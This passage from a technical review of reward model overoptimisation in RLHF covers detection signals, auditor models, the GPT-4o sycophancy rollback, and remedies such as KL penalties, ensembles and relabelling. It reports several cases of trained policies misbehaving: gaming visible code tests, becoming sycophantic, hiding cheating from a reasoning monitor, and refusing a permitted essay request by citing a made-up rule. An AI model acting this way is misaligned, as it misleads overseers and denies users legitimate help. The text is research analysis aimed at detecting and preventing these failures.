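| A later checkpoint wins 45% against an earlier one | 785 |
| The same, but the change is 10 points | 200 |
| The win rate against a fixed opponent falls from 60% to 55% | 1,530 per checkpoint |
| A 5-point change, tested at ten checkpoints with a correction for repeated testing | 1,330 per test |
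| A 5-point change in which answer is truly better, when raters are right 84% of the time | 1,700 |

Comparing two checkpoints directly takes about a quarter of the judgements needed to compare both with a fixed opponent. Without the correction for repeated testing, ten independent tests of a policy that never changes would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Replies from the same conversation aren't independent, so a test like Bai and colleagues' needs more pairs than the table shows.

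Testing whether people see the improvement that the reward model predicts takes far fewer human comparisons. If a new checkpoint's answers score one point higher than the old one's, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will prefer them 73% of the time. If the real figure is 55%, about 50 pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall. The policy may still be improving at this stage, but most of the predicted improvement is not real.

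Bai and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that people preferred the later snapshots by much less than the reward model had predicted. Much of the gap came from a difference between the training and test conversations rather than from overoptimisation. During training, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the tests the snapshots wrote every reply. When the researchers ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' test conversations, its predictions were considerably closer to the workers' choices. A developer should therefore have people judge the same answers that the reward model scored.

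The same judgements also show how accurate the reward model is on new answers. Bai and colleagues' final reward model ordered 74% of test pairs correctly when the answers came mostly from their early models, 70% when they came from best-of-n sampling and 67% when they came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Some of this decline is expected, because better answers are harder to tell apart.

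Blind comparison removes the reward model's private errors but not the raters' own, such as a taste for flattery.

### Signs that cost almost nothing

Most training software already records KL divergence, and a sudden jump suggests that the policy has found a new way to earn reward. But Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, point out that KL divergence treats changes in every direction alike. A policy that starts praising the user's question in 90% of its answers instead of 10% adds only about 1.8 nats, which would be easy to miss in Bai and colleagues' runs, where the total typically ranged up to 100.

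Answer length is just as easy to track, but longer answers may be better ones. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with ordinary PPO, and its average answer grew from 142 to 341 tokens. Overlap with reference summaries peaked early and then declined, yet the final policy scored 24.1, slightly above the starting model's 22.8. The researchers couldn't have told from the growth in length alone whether overlap had already peaked. Grouping answers by length and checking whether reward has risen within each group is more informative.

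A policy that is converging on formulaic answers also gives less varied ones. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that late in training the answers to a prompt become more alike and the reward model gives them nearly identical scores. RLOO and GRPO already sample several answers per prompt, so recording the spread of their scores requires no extra sampling or scoring. The spread also shrinks when a policy learns to give the right answer reliably, so a narrow spread alone doesn't show overoptimisation.

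Stock phrases are easier to interpret. Lambert's *Lecture 9* lists some from early chat models, such as "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model", along with repetition, hedging and constant apology. A developer can find such phrases without knowing them in advance by counting every sequence of a few words in the policy's answers, comparing the counts with the reference policy's, and having somebody read the fifty sequences whose counts have risen most. This would immediately have found the pleas for help in Stiennon and colleagues' overoptimised summaries. It works less well for flattery, which a policy can word differently each time.

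Finally, scores can rise above those in the reward model's training data. Early policies trained by Bai and colleagues gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, for example advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. The researchers plotted the policy's helpfulness and harmlessness scores separately, alongside the scores of answers in the comparison data. Helpfulness was well within the range of the data, but harmlessness was in its upper tail, where the reward model had few training examples. A single average over all prompts could have hidden this difference. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimised for harmlessness and underoptimised for helpfulness, and they partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

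Training is meant to raise scores, so an unusually high score shows only that the reward model is extrapolating, and it may be doing so correctly. Beigi and colleagues found that, among answers a reward model scored above 0.85, good ones averaged 0.91 and exploitative ones 0.89, so a limit on the score would have removed both.

### Disagreement and outliers

Several reward models can give an estimate of uncertainty that a single one can't. The developer scores each answer with all of them, puts the scores on a common scale and computes their standard deviation. If the average standard deviation rises during a run, the policy is moving towards answers whose value the preference data doesn't settle. (Developers also use such ensembles to set the reward itself.)

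Disagreement between reward models misses errors that all the models share, as does the gap between train and test models. Beigi and colleagues compared their own method with one that uses disagreement to find exploitable answers and retrains on them. The rival method produced a policy that was sycophantic in 47.6% of tests, compared with 36.4% for their own, and they attribute its results to biases the reward models share. This evidence is indirect because it compares two training methods, not two detectors.

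Other monitors use the reward model's internal representations. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with an information bottleneck. The model compresses the prompt and answer into a short, noisy list of numbers and computes the score from that list alone. Training favours lists that predict the human choice and penalises any other information in them. The lists for overoptimised answers tend to lie far from those for answers by the supervised model that the policy started from.

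To measure this, the researchers group the policy's answers into clusters $C_i$, find the centre of each cluster, and take the distance $d_i$ from that centre to the nearest answer by the supervised model. Their Cluster Separation Index is

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of answers in the cluster. Because this is a sum, doubling the sample roughly doubles the index, so every checkpoint needs the same number of answers. When a policy trained against a standard reward model, the index jumped between 600 and 700 steps and stayed high. The monitor was InfoRM in this case too, so a developer can use it to watch a run that optimises another reward model. It has to be InfoRM or something similar, however, because in ordinary reward models outliers had little to do with overoptimisation.

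Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace the clusters with a statistical test. They compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the supervised model's answers in the compressed space, and then each new answer's squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2 = (s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)$$

Here $s$ is the answer's position. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the supervised model's answers vary little. If those answers are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, so each new answer gets a p-value. The monitor flags answers with a p-value below 0.01 and reports the share flagged. It should flag about 1% of the supervised model's answers by chance. In a sample of 1,000, a share above 2% would be very unlikely without a real change.

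The pattern held for four language models on 15 datasets, but the evidence depends on GPT-4's labels of which answers were overoptimised. These labels were based on a list of known symptoms, which in the 2024 version were excessive caution, replies that miss the user's intention, and repetitive or meaningless text. Such answers are almost bound to look unusual. Answers from a policy that has become slightly too agreeable may stay well inside the normal range, and unusual answers could also come from a policy that has learned something valuable.

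Wang and colleagues describe an internal signal that takes less compute to monitor, a sharp drop in the size of the activations in the policy's final layer. This drop may mean that the policy's answers no longer depend on the prompt, and detecting it requires no additional model. Wang and colleagues also review Evaluator Stress Tests, which alter the formatting of some answers and the content of others, then compare how much the reward model's scores change. If formatting affects the scores more than content does, the latest gains are suspect.

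### Training an auditor

All these monitors can detect the reward model's weaknesses only after the policy has found them. Beigi and colleagues look for them beforehand by training two models against each other. A "hacker" policy learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. An "auditor", a small network that takes the reward model's internal representation of an answer as input, learns to estimate the probability that the answer is genuinely good. The hacker also loses reward when the auditor flags its answer, so it has to keep finding exploits that the auditor can't yet detect.

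The auditor needs examples of both kinds. The good ones are preferred answers from the original comparisons. The bad ones have to come from the hacker, but some of the hacker's high-scoring answers really are good. To sort them, the researchers use

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

$G$ is the amount by which the hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Inside the reward model, the hacker's answer and the preferred answer each differ from the rejected answer in some direction, and $C$ measures how closely those two directions match. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the hacker's answer 4, so $G = 2$. If the directions nearly match, with $C = 0.9$, then $S$ is 0.2 and the hacker's answer may be a real improvement. If $C = 0.2$, then $S$ is 1.6 and the answer looks like an exploit.

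On 500 good and 500 exploitative answers with similarly high rewards, the auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 and 0.21 respectively. GPT-4, given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. When given one answer of each kind, the auditor gave the good one the higher estimate 82% of the time. The paper also reports error rates of 4% to 9%, but a detector with error rates that low would rank at least 85% of such pairs correctly. The two results must therefore come from different tests, and the 82% is the safer guide.

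The good answers in these tests came from the preference dataset, not from the policy, so the auditor might partly be detecting where an answer came from. That can't be the whole explanation, because the auditor also worked on the policy's own answers. The researchers multiplied each reward by the auditor's estimate raised to a power of 2 or 3. With a power of 2, an estimate of 0.89 preserves 79% of the reward and an estimate of 0.21 only 4%. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

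| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary PPO | PPO with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Programs that game visible tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

A developer who only wants to monitor the run can track the share of answers that the auditor rejects. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the share of high-scoring but suspect answers grew with each checkpoint, reaching 26% for sycophancy, 40% for length and 42% for code. The three problems developed at different speeds. With sycophancy, reward and true performance rose together for a long time before diverging. In the coding task, the policy learned early on to game the tests, and true performance soon collapsed below its starting level. A weekly check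 might be enough to catch the sycophancy but come too late to help with the coding problem.

An auditor mainly detects the kinds of exploit its hacker has found. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, ranked 75% to 77% of pairs correctly, but those transferred to or from coding ranked only 55% to 62% correctly. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may miss faults that come from the preference data itself. If raters rewarded flattery, for example, the reward model associates flattery with good answers.

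Using a monitor's output as part of the reward also rewards the policy for evading the monitor. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to keep cheating while hiding their intentions from a monitor that read their reasoning. At least one check should therefore have no influence on training.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a commercial model passing its tests and still getting worse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update over 24 and 25 April that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

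The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Lambert suspects the cause was a general tendency of reinforcement learning to improve whichever objective is easiest to improve.

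Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy either. It launched the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

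The A/B tests were a weak check because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A policy that had learned to win users' approval was bound to do well in the tests. The tests therefore shared errors with the reward, as a second reward model can.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests to its deployment process and committed to treating problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release.

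### Which signals come early enough?

The earliest possible warning would come before training starts. *SimHack* (2026) attempts to provide one for automated rewards by simulating how the policy's behaviour will change and predicting the step at which half of its sampled attempts will exploit the reward. In real training runs, choosing prompts using these predictions delayed the exploitation. For a chat model, however, half is a very late threshold for a warning.

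For signals during the run, few studies measure how much warning a developer gets before quality falls. The order below, from the strongest evidence to the weakest, is therefore a judgement:

1. Blind comparisons by people, set against the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues' raters saw smaller gains than predicted while the policy was still improving. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula also implies that the policy has made three quarters of its total gain by half the distance to the peak, so new checkpoints should win by less and less well before they start to lose.
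2. A separately trained reward model. Its score visibly parted from the train model's during the runs, but Bai and colleagues collected their human ratings on other runs, so nobody knows whether the gap opened before quality peaked.
3. A trained auditor. The share of suspect answers grew along with the damage in three tasks, but this comes from a single paper and from exploits that the auditor had learned to recognise.
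4. Outliers in InfoRM's compressed space. The jump is easy to see, but Miao and colleagues concede that their 2024 monitor reacts with some delay.
5. Scores above the range of the training data. Bai and colleagues used these to explain a failure that they had already noticed.
6. Disagreement within an ensemble, which can warn of unfamiliar answers but not of errors that all its members share.
7. KL divergence, length, diversity and repeated phrases. These change in successful runs too, so they are most useful for deciding when to pay for a human comparison.

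## What prevents or delays overoptimisation?

A developer who expects quality to fall during a training run can limit how much the policy changes, make the reward harder to exploit, or retrain the reward model on the policy's current answers. These remedies address different errors and require very different amounts of resources.

### Keeping the policy close

The KL penalty is the usual restraint, and a small example shows what it can and can't do. Suppose the reference policy writes the student's email well 50% of the time, writes a mediocre draft 49% of the time, and apologises four times in the other 1%. The true qualities are 1, 0 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the draft with four apologies a 2. The exact solution of the training objective then depends on the KL coefficient as follows:

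| KL coefficient | Share of drafts with four apologies | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.59 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 52% | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | −1.00 |

A strong KL penalty lets the policy learn from the reward model's correct scores before the error outweighs them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives the general formula for the gold reward lost by training on a proxy. The formula includes an answer's error as $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, so the influence of an overrated answer grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

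Their results also let a developer calculate a table like this one before training. If $g$ is true quality and $r$ the reward model's score, the ideal policy's average quality is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

Every term on the right depends only on the reference policy's answers, so the developer needs just a sample of them, their scores, and some trusted judgement of their quality. The experiments estimated the gain in the reward model's own score. Fewer than a thousand answers per prompt were usually enough for this, although small coefficients need more. The calculation can't reveal errors on answers too rare to appear in the sample. It also assumes that training finds the exact solution, and the researchers' PPO and GRPO runs fell well short of it even after an extensive search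 for good settings.

Evidence from real training runs is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that varying the KL penalty didn't change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. A penalty made gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have done. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold grew. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

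Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, reached a similar conclusion with newer models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored each answer without reasoning first. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had labelled the judge's training data and served as the gold standard. Policies trained with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all showed similar reward hacking.

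The best evidence for the penalty comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, tuned each method separately, and stopped every run early on the basis of its win rate on training prompts. If the penalty were only a form of early stopping, it should have added little. These are the win rates against reference answers:

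| Restraint, with early stopping | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The penalty added four to nine points. The disagreement may be due to the algorithms. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows its drift from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues' version of GRPO also clips its updates. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect, and only the KL penalty, when they used one, could slow the drift in this way. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

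A useful penalty can also limit how much a model improves. In the same paper, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics with a rule-based reward solved 52.1% of test problems without a penalty and 44.2% with one. The reward was fairly reliable, so the penalty mainly prevented the model from learning.

Early stopping uses the least compute of the restraints because it shortens the run. It also lets the developer compare saved checkpoints and pick one afterwards, whereas a penalty requires the developer to guess its strength before training. But early stopping depends on a signal that quality has stopped improving, and all the available signals are incomplete. Ackermann and colleagues had an unusually good one because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied their preference labels and judged their checkpoints. A penalty keeps working even when nobody notices the decline, provided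 that the reward model's errors are light-tailed, as in Kwa and colleagues' analysis.

### Avoiding fragile exploits

The reference resets in the table make the KL penalty less restrictive. The developer periodically replaces the reference policy in the penalty with the current policy, then continues training. In theory, this should be no safer than using a weaker penalty. Each stage multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, so after $i$ stages the ideal policy is the same as for a single run with the coefficient $\beta/i$. For example, five stages at 0.5 should end at the same policy as one long run at 0.1.

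Ackermann and colleagues found that resets did better than any fixed coefficient they tried on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Resets raised the win rate to 78.1%, from 62.2% with an ordinary penalty. Two other models improved by 8 and 16 points, and a fourth, which already won 82.5% of comparisons, didn't improve.

The researchers noticed that when they continued each stage after the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. They think many exploits are narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change to the policy would lose most of the gain. True quality usually changes little between nearly identical answers, so a steep change in score is probably an error. Training long enough for the gradient to shrink tends to move the policy off such peaks.

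Gradient regularisation aims for this directly by maximising

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward, $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method doesn't penalise distance from the reference policy at all. It needs a second gradient calculation, which in one experiment lengthened each update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds anyway.

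It had the highest win rate at every size in the table above. When the researchers repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with two more reward models, its advantage over a KL penalty was larger with the weaker reward models. With the most accurate one, reference resets did slightly better.

The results come from one research group and cover models of up to 3 billion parameters. The supporting theory covers continuous actions, but text is discrete. The researchers also acknowledge that a reward model could have broad, flat regions of undeserved reward, and that the method might then steer the policy towards them. A general preference for longer answers seems to create such a region, because a padded answer keeps its high score when a few words change.

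### Scoring answers more cautiously

Several reward models can score an answer together. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the average of $k$ models with two more conservative rules:

$$r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The first uses the models' lowest score. The second subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean $\bar r$, so it penalises answers on which the models disagree.

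Suppose five reward models score the draft with four apologies at 3, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and all give a good draft 1.1. The average ranks the apologetic draft higher, at 1.2. The minimum gives it 0.5, and the variance rule with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives it 0.77, so both rank the good draft higher. If all five models had scored the apologetic draft at 3, none of the rules would have helped.

Coste and colleagues copied Gao and colleagues' synthetic design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and much smaller proxies. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. With best-of-n, ensembles raised final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The conservative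 rules for combining scores showed no overoptimisation up to 12,500 samples, but the plain average showed some when labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

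The result looks less impressive on human preference data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models per task. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members didn't. The 25 reward models for each task and size had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. But as a policy trained against one of them, their scores for its answers increasingly diverged, especially between models with different pretraining.

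Researchers used best-of-n with 3-billion-parameter reward models to select summaries of Reddit posts. The selected summaries beat the starting policy's in 85.3% of comparisons with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have made some of the same mistakes as the ensembles. When the researchers judged policies trained with reinforcement learning using a separate language model, they saw more reward hacking.

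They also found exploits that even the more varied ensembles failed to prevent. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the researchers trained a policy for factual accuracy, its summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases that resemble their training data, but far from that data they can all make the same mistake.

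Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an averaged ensemble of $k$ reward models grows, the quality of the policy trained on it approaches that of a policy trained on the members' long-run average, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{k}$. Five members therefore remove about 55% of the typical independent error, and 25 remove 80%. Adding members does not remove any error in the long-run average itself.

Taking the minimum also requires the reward models' scores to share a baseline. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all the scores for a prompt, so one model might score every answer two points lower than the others do, and the minimum would then always be that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty during reward model training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. In their experiments, the minimum still did worse than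 the other rules, and the plain average was usually the best or close to it.

An ensemble of five also has to score every answer five times. Weight averaging avoids this by merging the models into one:

$$\phi_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ are the weights of reward model $i$. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single one. But averaging generally works only for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, and this rules out the more varied ensembles that did best for Eisenstein and colleagues. In Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, merging the reward models from successive rounds of training gave about the same results as averaging their scores, and neither clearly beat using the latest model alone. The authors note that earlier work had found weight averaging better than ensembles, but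 there the models had learned from more similar data.

A developer can also reshape the score of a single reward model so that extreme values matter less. One way is to compare each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt and use

$$r' = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers the new answer, so a lead of 2 points becomes a reward of 0.88 and a lead of 10 points becomes a reward of almost exactly 1. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, increasing the lead from 2 to 10 multiplies an answer's odds by about 3.3. If the raw score were the reward, the same increase would multiply them by $e^{80}$.

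Bounding the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart and takes almost no extra work. But it shrinks the differences in reward among the best answers, so learning slows once most answers beat the reference. It also doesn't correct the reward of an answer that is overrated within the normal range. In Liu and colleagues' KL experiments, policies exploited a judge that gave scores from 0 to 9. Ackermann and colleagues had a small language model grade mathematics answers from 1 to 5 and gave it the correct answer to each problem. Without regularisation, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 1.9% of test problems after training, down from 37.5% before.

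### New labels for the current policy

None of these methods gives the reward model new information about the answers it misjudges. Bai and colleagues provided it by collecting human comparisons of their latest policies' answers about once a week and training new reward models and policies on the enlarged dataset. They wanted more data on high-scoring answers, where their reward models had been least reliable.

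Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for gold reward in reinforcement learning, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, where $d$ is the square root of KL divergence and $\beta$ is now the coefficient that produces the decline. Divide a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each covering $d/k$ with a new reward model. One round gains

$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = \frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta \ln k\big)$$

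and $k$ of them gain

$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta\, d \ln k$$

The extra gain is $\beta d \ln k$, assuming that every new reward model has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as the first and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up to $d$.

With the illustrative values used earlier, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a single run peaks at $d = 2.72$ with a gold reward of 1.36. Covering the same distance in four rounds raises the gold reward by 1.88, to 3.24. Increasing the number of rounds from one to two provides half of that gain, and increasing it from three to four provides only about a fifth. If the policy can also move further, the formula predicts that the peak's distance and height both grow in proportion to $k$, so four rounds would allow a gold reward of 5.44.

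The formula can't hold for large $k$, because dividing a run into ever shorter rounds would then make the gain unlimited. Gao and colleagues say that it must fail below some minimum distance per round, which they didn't measure.

Wolf and colleagues measured four rounds in a synthetic experiment. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 prompts. Most of the reward models had 70 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. Gold reward improved with each round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third. The first round's policy had negative gold rewards beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised model kept positive gold rewards even at high KL divergence. Every version still overoptimised slightly.

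The shrinking gains fit the logarithm in Gao and colleagues' formula, but not a peak that grows by the same amount each round. Neither assumption held, though, so the experiment isn't a clean test. In the most reliable version, each round started again from the supervised model, as in Bai and colleagues' work, so the distances didn't accumulate across rounds. Each reward model in that version was also trained on the labels from all rounds so far, which should lower $\beta$ as the data grow.

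Results were much worse when each round continued from the previous policy, as the derivation assumes. A policy that had overoptimised in the second round never recovered, partly because its answers had become too uniform for further training to change much. But these rounds ran for 6,000 steps each with hardly any KL penalty, whereas the derivation assumes short rounds that end before the policy overoptimises much. A developer who wants to build on the previous policy should therefore stop each round early. Starting again each round is safer, but it loses what the previous policy learned.

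More labels alone can't explain the improvement. Some versions used only the latest labels, or a sample of the same size from all rounds, so the last reward model had no more data than the first. They still did much better than the first round, particularly at high KL divergence. Pooling all labels worked best, at least between 50 and 200 nats. With reward models of 160 million parameters, ensembles of reward models from different rounds did almost as well.

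### Updating the reward model without new labels

In their 2026 paper on real-time reward models, Huang and colleagues propose R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step without new human judgements. An ordinary reward model receives only the text of an answer, but R2M's reward model also receives the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy predicts its next token. The idea is that these contain information about how the policy has changed.

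It works as follows:

1. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the software saves the final layer's hidden states for each one.
2. An attention module extracts a summary of these states, and the reward model combines it with its own representation of the answer. The weight on its own representation starts at 1 and falls along a cosine curve to a set minimum.
3. The combined representation determines the score, and the policy trains on the scores as usual.
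4. For each prompt, the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a new chosen and rejected pair. The reward model trains on these pairs, but only its attention module and scoring layer change.

The loss in the last step is $0.7\,L_{\text{BT}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{entropy}}$, where $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and $L_{\text{entropy}}$ rewards larger differences among the scores for one prompt. The added time and memory are small because most of the reward model stays frozen.

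| | RLOO | RLOO with R2M |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, Qwen2.5-3B | 21.9% | 24.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, Llama 3 8B | 28.4% | 34.5% |
| Win rate on Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 75.3% | 81.6% |

On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% after training with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy. The hidden states seem to matter, since replacing them with random noise lowered the Llama result from 34.5% to 25.4%, below that of ordinary RLOO.

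It is harder to say whether R2M prevents overoptimisation, because its new pairs come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model already overrates apologies, the draft with four of them becomes the "chosen" answer, and the update strengthens that preference. A control experiment shows the danger of such self-training. When the researchers updated the scoring layer in a similar way but left out the hidden states, chat results improved a little, but the win rate on summaries fell from 75.3% to 66.9%.

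The accuracy figures also come from ready-made pairs rather than from answers the policy gave late in training, where overoptimisation would appear. R2M's policies moved further from the reference policy and still had better final win rates. That is encouraging, but a curve of gold reward over a longer run would be more convincing.

### Costs and uses

Some methods make a weaker reward model usable for a short run, while others let a developer train against the same one for longer. The last column is partly a judgement, since few of the experiments measured how much longer a run could safely last.

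| Method | Error it addresses | Extra cost | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Any error that grows with distance | Evaluating checkpoints, less training | A weaker reward model for a short run |
| KL penalty | Errors on answers that the reference policy rarely gives | One more model to run, slower improvement | A weaker reward model for a short run |
| Gradient regularisation | Exploits that a small change would break | A second gradient per update | A weaker reward model, perhaps for a longer run |
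| Conservative ensemble | Errors that differ between reward models | Training and running about five reward models | A longer run with reward models of the same size |
| Weight averaging | The same, among closely related models | Training several, running one | Little beyond a single model in Wolf and colleagues' tests |
| Bounded reward | Extreme scores | Almost none | Protection from rare huge errors, but not a longer run in general |
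| New human labels | Errors on the current policy's answers | Raters' time in every round | A longer run, in stages |
| R2M | Changes in the policy that the frozen reward model misses | Small | Possibly a longer run, if the original scores are mostly right |

Combining methods makes sense when they address different errors. The clearest case is Coste and colleagues' use of an ensemble with a weak KL penalty. The ensemble handled disagreements among the reward models, and the penalty kept the policy away from answers that all of them scored too highly. Adding weight averaging to an ensemble drawn from the same pretrained model would probably help much less.

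Collecting new human labels is the most expensive remedy, so a developer might use a penalty or an ensemble to collect them less often.

### When the labels are wrong

None of these methods corrects a bias in the human labels. If raters prefer flattery, every member of an ensemble learns to reward it, and raters will choose the flattering answer again in the next round. If raters prefer slightly longer answers that are no better, new labels can stop the reward model from also giving high scores to very long answers, but they can't remove its bias towards slightly longer ones.

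Liu and colleagues' main experiment is an extreme example. They replaced the judges that scored answers directly with judges that reasoned before scoring, and trained these to imitate both the reasoning and the scores of the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. This seemed to prevent overoptimisation. A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge kept improving according to the gold judge, whereas earlier policies had collapsed. However, running the reasoning judges took as many machines as training the policy.

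When the researchers then read the answers, they found that the policy had refused a request for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. It cited a made-up rule against writing essays and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave this answer 9 out of 9, even though the researchers had already added a rule against such answers to its instructions after seeing policies try to manipulate judges in preliminary runs. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

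## How have developers chosen between offline and online training?

No developer appears to have published a numerical threshold that a reward model must reach before online training begins, such as agreeing with annotators as often as they agree with each other. In technical reports, developers mostly cite compute, stability and the results of trial runs as reasons for their choice. Since 2025, many have also considered whether a program can check the answer, because then they don't need a learned reward model.

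### From InstructGPT to Llama 3

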